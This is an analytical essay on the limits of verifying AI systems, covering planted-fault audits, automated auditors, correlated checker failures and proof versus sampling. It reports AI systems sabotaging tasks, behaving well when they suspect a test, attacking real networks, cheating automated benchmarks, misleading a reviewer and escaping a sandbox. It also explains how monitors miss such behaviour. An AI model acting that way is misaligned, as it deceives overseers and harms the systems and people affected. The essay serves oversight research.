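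The agent had collected the evidence against the other two. It almost always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost these warnings when it summarised thousands of transcripts. Even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs' averages look normal. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

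A person reading transcripts might miss subtler sabotage. If a model worked only slightly below its ability, each lapse would look like an honest mistake, and an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents make such comparisons effectively.

### How much a small test set can show

Someone who picked three of the five models at random would be right one time in ten. Bowman's result is better evidence than a lucky guess at those odds, because he also found clear examples of sabotage, but we can learn little from it about how often the procedure would fail.

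The sampling formula for data-centre re-runs applies here too: an auditor that misses a fraction m of all faults finds all n planted ones with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. After a perfect score, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
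| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The possible miss rate is even higher for an auditor with an imperfect score. By the same kind of calculation, the agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours could have a miss rate as high as 61%.

AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, but only 14 flaws. More runs on the same flaws would measure the auditor's success on them more precisely, but wouldn't show how well it would do on other flaws.

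The formula also assumes that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults that matter, but researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of and know how to train into a model. The 14% limit therefore applies only to faults like the 20 planted ones.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with brief, narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues note can leave readable traces inside the model. A natural fault may develop gradually throughout training and affect behaviour more diffusely. But a model with a natural fault hasn't been trained not to confess it, so some natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones.

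Incidents in 2026 gave evidence about natural faults. Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

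Once people know about a natural fault, they can use it for testing, as they would a planted one. Anthropic replayed the incidents to its monitors. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the target as a simulation.

The company's search for further incidents had a similar built-in check. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained a fourth incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found all four again and nothing else as serious. By the formula above, finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The four incidents all came from exercises built by a single outside partner, so they are not a varied sample.

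### When a model suspects a test

An audit can also fail because the model recognises it. In one transcript from the sabotage experiment, an unauthorised person ordered a saboteur to release an AI model. The saboteur refused, reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing would earn trust it could use for sabotage later. The auditor could read this reasoning, but someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

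Developers have tried to make audits look more like ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed instructions and a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite before sending. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The developers had worked from cases in which a model said it was being tested, and they had no firm evidence about how much unspoken recognition had fallen. Several models also took fewer drastic, unrequested actions, probably because the temptations had become less obvious and the models sometimes missed them. The improved scores therefore didn't necessarily show that the models behaved better.

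In another study on the company's alignment blog, Anthropic fellows gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. This raised the audits' win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8%, so they still lost most of them. How often the models hacked their rewards did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring for this one behaviour.

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while it attacked. When Anthropic recreated the scenario, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behavior on a real network is hard to predict.

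A planted-fault test overstates an auditor's ability if models with natural faults behave better when they suspect a test but models with planted faults don't. Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteur models to recognise audits and behave well during them. An auditor's success rate on such models would be more informative.

### Automated researchers and the tests they could not see

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, went further and had AI agents repair flawed models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and leaks of private information. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, training it for about 30 minutes per attempt.

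Three to five public benchmarks measured progress on each problem. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, going from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't neglect one benchmark and make up for it on the others.

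The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. They didn't know that each problem had one more benchmark, which the operating system blocked them from accessing. A separate program scored the agent's work only after a monitor had read and approved its code. The top-scoring method improved on the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then ran a final test with Petri, which had not been used to choose the methods, and the improvement held in almost every case.

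The check for side effects was weaker. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten repaired models, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check missed these drops because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each writing proposals for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of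 labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of which reran the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents, the monitors and the reviewer of the flagged cases were all Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri's auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may share blind spots. Planting known examples of cheating in the records would help researchers estimate any cheating the monitor missed.

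### Who tests a new oversight tool

The same precautions would apply to an AI system that builds an oversight tool, such as a new auditing agent. People could hold back a set of flawed and sound models, run the new auditor on them, and tell the builder as little as possible about the results.

Researchers can easily end up testing a tool on the models they used to develop it. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. In one of their two showcase examples, a tool that reads a model's internal features raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but the model tested was one of those 12.

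In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately dropped the separation between target and test. Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores as its target. The repaired model reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was trying to raise Petri scores, they could no longer serve as an independent test. As with training against an AI judge, part of the gain could come from learning what Petri rewards.

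Who controls the test also matters. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation, so Petri's developer no longer builds the Claude models that Petri audits. However, the standard seed instructions are public, and any model developer can train on them.

### Handing over work in steps

Some people propose delegating oversight to AI in stages, starting with narrow jobs whose results people can check, such as running audits or reviewing code for sabotage, and handing over more as the AI builds a record of good work. The experiments give this some support. An agent produced far more transcripts than a person could have, and a person made good use of them in two hours. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, versus $150 for human ones. Earlier in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed human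 researchers at another well-defined problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

Having people do all the oversight themselves is also risky, because they will have to skip a growing share of it as models and transcripts multiply. If they instead delegate to tools one step at a time, they can at least take back a job when a tool fails at it.

The main objection is that a record on easy tasks is weak evidence about performance on hard ones. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research is dangerous where people can't judge the results well, because mistakes go unnoticed. A thousand successes on checkable tasks put a tight limit on the failure rate for those tasks, but a model that cheated only when nobody could check would have the same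 record.

A good record for one model is also weak evidence about its successor, because behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next. In Anthropic's recreation of the cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

If each tool is approved only by the one before it, and each approval has an independent 5% chance of passing a faulty tool, the chance of at least one bad approval in ten steps is about 40%. Milawa's chain of checkers avoided this because each step had a proof that covered every case. AI auditors have only success rates, so people would do better to test every new tool themselves on faults that neither the tool nor its builder has seen.

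Planted faults can extend an automated reviewer's track record to some harder tasks. A researcher who can't tell whether a long piece of AI safety research is correct can still insert an error and see whether the reviewer finds it. This would expose a reviewer that misses known kinds of mistake in difficult work, but not one that misses mistakes nobody has thought to plant or deliberately overlooks errors made by another copy of itself.

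## What the cases share and where the chains break

The nine cases give four kinds of assurance. A proof shows that a statement follows from fixed rules. Code identity means the program that ran is the one people read. A probability bound limits how often something is wrong. A record shows how a tool did on problems whose answers people already knew. A record is weaker assurance than a proof, even for an auditor that finds every planted fault.

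| Case | Small part | What it checks | Kind of assurance | Still trusted | How it failed or came under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | A 357-byte seed program | That each later tool comes from readable source | Identity of code | The source code, operating system and hardware | One tampered tool infected almost all the NixOS programs tested |
| Lean | A kernel of several thousand lines | Each step of a proof | Proof | The theorem's wording and the runtime | Developers fixed eight soundness bugs in a month |
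| Solvers | A certificate checker | Each step of a solver's argument | Proof | The parser and the translation of the problem | drat-trim misread a number and accepted a false proof |
| Verified checkers | A proof about the checker itself | Whether the checker can accept anything false | Proof | Another proof assistant and a model of the processor | Lean4Lean's unfinished proofs did not cover the code with the Collatz bug |
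| Attested hardware | A security chip and its signing key | Which program the machine loaded | Identity of code | The manufacturer and whoever holds the machine | Researchers extracted signing keys with cheap devices |
| Data centre | Re-runs of a random sample | Whether outputs match the declared model | Probability | That all traffic passes the taps | Nobody has built the full system |
| Agent benchmark | A short grading rule | Whether the saved files meet the rule | Proof, but only about the files | The task and the reference answer | Only 19 of 84 passes cleared four further checks |
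| AI judge | A few hundred human labels | The judge's average error | Probability | The labels and the random draw | Reused labels put the better model 33 points behind |
| Automated auditor | Planted faults | How many of them the auditor finds | Record on known answers | That natural faults resemble planted ones | Anthropic's audits gave no warning of its models' attacks on real systems |

Most of these failures happen because the specification differs from what people meant, several checkers share a fault, or something the trusted part depends on is unsound.

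### A correct check of the wrong statement

Specifications go wrong in almost every case, usually without an attacker. Eigner and colleagues list some very small slips. Lean defines the greatest lower bound of an empty set as 0, so a quantity that doesn't exist can look well defined. If an AI system translates "odd" as "prime", the formal statement still compiles. In one 2026 project, AI systems translated 26 textbooks into Lean and other AI systems did most of the checking that the meaning was preserved, but many statements were still wrong. One reason is that an AI system often revises its translation until Lean accepts it, which rewards changing the argument as much as translating it faithfully.

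A better kernel doesn't help with this. Eigner and colleagues instead propose finalizing the list of claims before any tool runs. Each tool's version then comes directly from that list, because translating one tool's code into another's would copy any misreading. An auditor translates each version back into plain words, then plants faults in the specification by changing one condition at a time and repeating the check. If a proof still passes without a condition it should need, something is wrong. The published trial of their mathematical tools covers only two claims, so there is little evidence yet of how many mistakes the procedure would catch.

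### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

People often respond to a faulty checker by adding another. Engineers did this with ordinary software decades ago. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The method works best if the programs fail independently, meaning that when one fails on an input, the other is no more likely to fail on it.

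Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

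Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the preliminary analysis found that every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the point used as the corner of the angle might not lie between the other two.

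The independence calculation treats all tests as equally hard. Some inputs may be difficult enough that programmers who share no ideas still fail on the same ones. Knight and Leveson reply that why programs fail on the same input doesn't matter for reliability. They are cautious about generalizing the result because they used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. They conclude that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

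*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of the 69 programs the agents attempted in three programming languages, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Writing in another language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

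Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

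### Why two 1% risks rarely make 0.01%

Suppose each of two checkers misses a fraction p of errors. If they fail independently, both miss the same error with probability p². If their failures have correlation r, the probability is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

For two checkers that each miss 1% of errors, even a small correlation removes much of the benefit:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Compared with independence |
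| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 6 times |
| 0.22 | 0.23% | 23 times |
| 0.56 | 0.56% | 56 times |

The correlation of 0.22 comes from two of Knight and Leveson's programs. One failed 2,297 times in a million tests and the other 936 times. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on the same test about twice, but this happened 325 times.

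The more reliable the checkers are, the more a given correlation between their misses matters. If two checkers each miss one error in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 means they both miss the same error 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

The 0.56 is the average correlation Hossain and colleagues found among three AI judges, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as similar as those of three Google models. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

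More accurate models tend to share more errors, so using better judges may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this pattern even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Adding weaker models can make a panel more varied, but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone reached 93.3%.

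Testers can't easily confirm that two checkers are independent. If each misses one error in 1,000, independent checkers would both miss only one in a million. Showing a joint rate that low with 95% confidence, by testing alone, takes about three million tests without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

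### Beneath the root of trust

A second kernel also gives little protection if both kernels run on the same faulty processor. A fault in a shared compiler, operating system or firmware can likewise defeat several checks at once. In the earlier cases, a tampered strip tool survived a change of compiler, and an overflow in Lean's runtime led to a false proof, although the kernel's own code showed no sign of the problem.

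Users can also add to the code they must trust without noticing. For example, a Lean proof that uses native_decide relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. According to Trail of Bits, the string-handling fault behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Checking the kernel, however carefully, did not protect anyone who allowed native_decide.

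Most of the known breaks at this level took deliberate effort, such as building a device to read a machine's memory traffic, whereas misstated tasks and skipped grading happen by accident. An evaluator who trusts the machine's owner should therefore usually spend more time on the specification than on the processor, but rival governments have to worry about both.

### One example or every case

A checker can confirm a single proof, but nobody can confirm that a model never misbehaves by checking examples one at a time. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain the difference using two kinds of statement from logic:

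- A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement claims that something passing a check exists, such as a proof of a theorem. One example, called a *witness*, establishes it.
- A Π₁ ("pi-one") statement claims that every case passes, such as "no input lets an agent escape from this sandbox". One counterexample refutes it, but no list of passed tests establishes it unless the list covers every case.

Kang and Kim apply this to two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents escaped a sandbox the company had tested, using a combination of flaws that no test had covered. In October, the company released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. In both cases, AI systems proposed candidates and a mechanical check showed which ones worked. The agents needed only one working attack to escape, so the sandbox's defenders had to rule out every attack. In mathematics, the goal was to find one valid proof.

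Better AI doesn't remove this difference. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a result that implies no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Kang and Kim use that result to show that any automatic search for attacks that stops after a limited number of attempts will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. A more capable AI system can find more attacks within the limit, but when every attempt fails, the results look the same whether no attack exists or the search hasn't reached one yet.

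Turing's result applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can be in. But even 1,000 bits of memory have more than 10³⁰⁰ possible states, too many to check in practice.

People can still prove that a particular program is safe. They usually look for an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad event. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and a program only ever adds 2 to it, the counter is always even, so people can know without running the program that the counter never reaches an odd number.

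Kang and Kim argue that such a proof moves the remaining risk to four places:

- The verifier may accept an invalid proof.
- The logical theory may be inconsistent, in which case it can prove false statements.
- The formal definition of "safe" may not match what people mean.
- The model of the system may not match the system in use.

They place the July failure under the last of these. The tests treated the package registry as a way to download software, but agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the tested model would not have prevented the escape.

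Kang and Kim's list fits the nine cases well but barely covers shared faults. They suggest checking a proof again with an independent verifier, and how much that helps depends on how often both verifiers fail on the same proof.

### Claims about rates

Most safety tests measure how often a model misbehaves and don't try to show that it never does. Kang and Kim treat a claim as assured only if a proof of it is available, with no degrees of assurance. By that standard, a system that has passed a million tests is "assured of nothing" about the next input. The standard is too strict for claims about how often a model misbehaves.

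Suppose a tester has 100,000 recorded replies and wants to know whether fewer than 1% are harmful. Reading all of them would settle the question. If the tester reads only 299, chosen at random, and finds no harmful ones, they can use the sampling formula from the earlier cases to conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. A single harmful reply wouldn't refute the claim. So the contrast between one witness and an endless list of cases doesn't apply here.

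Kang and Kim object that only the world determines a true probability. They consider it circular to assume, without proof, that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The objection is weak for the recorded replies, because the tester draws at random from a fixed list. It is much stronger for a claim about next year's users, whose prompts nobody can sample today.

Random sampling is also a poor guide to what attackers will find, because they search for the inputs that fail. If one prompt in a million draws a harmful reply, an attacker who tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a clever search would do better. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about three million harmless replies with no harmful ones, so testing for very rare behaviour quickly becomes impractical.

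### A score checked from end to end

A claim about a fixed safety test avoids the hardest of these problems. Suppose an AI judge reads a model's replies to 10,000 prompts and marks 3% as harmful. People then label a random sample of 1,000 replies. They find that the judge missed harmful replies that make up 1.5% of the sample and wrongly marked another 0.5% as harmful. The corrected rate is 3% + 1.5% − 0.5% = 4%, with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 4.9%.

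A reader who wants to rely on this result needs evidence for six links. The percentages in the table are illustrative, not measurements:

| Link | What people do | What could still go wrong | Illustrative chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Reviewers read the harness and the scoring rule | They miss a fault that changes the result | 6% |
| Build | Outsiders rebuild the program and get identical bits | They all used the same tampered tool | 0.1% |
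| Attested run | A chip signs hashes of the program, model and prompts | Someone forged the report with a stolen key | 1% |
| Scorer | A second program recalculates the total from the saved verdicts | Both programs make the same mistake | 1% |
| Judge correction | People label 1,000 random replies | The interval misses the true rate | 5% |
| Planted-fault check | Testers add 59 known harmful replies and confirm that all reach the judge | The harness loses at least 5% of harmful replies, but kept these 59 | 5% |

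The 6% for the source comes from assuming a 30% chance that the code has a serious fault and a 20% chance that the reviewers miss it. The planted replies test for the kind of fault that affected the airline benchmark, where many conversations never reached the grader. They need to resemble real replies in length and format, because a harness may lose only certain kinds of reply. If the harness loses fewer than 5% of harmful replies, the upper limit of the interval rises from 4.9% to at most about 5.2%.

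The *union bound* is a rule for combining these risks: the chance that at least one link fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. If two links can fail together, the sum counts that possibility twice, so it can be too high but never too low. Here the sum is:

6% + 0.1% + 1% + 1% + 5% + 5% = 18.1%

If the failures were independent, the exact figure would be about 16.9%, so dropping that assumption changes the result only slightly. The assumption matters far more when two checkers do the same job and only one has to work. Without any information about how their failures are related, the chance that both fail could be as high as the smaller of their two failure rates.

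The source, the judge correction and the planted-fault check make up 16 of the 18.1 points. Testers can reduce the last two with more data. About 1,700 labels would give a 99% interval of the same width, and 90 planted replies would reduce the planted-fault risk to about 1%. The total would then be 10.1%, including 6 points from the source. More labels would not reduce the source's share, because people would be labelling replies from a harness that might be faulty.

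The sum also leaves out two uncertainties that nobody has a sound way to express as a percentage: whether the prompts resemble what users ask, and whether the annotators and the reader mean the same thing by "harmful".

Testers could estimate the reviewers' 20% miss rate by planting faults in the code under review. If better review halved that rate, the total would fall from 10.1% to 7.1%. A perfect build would lower the total by only 0.1 percentage points.
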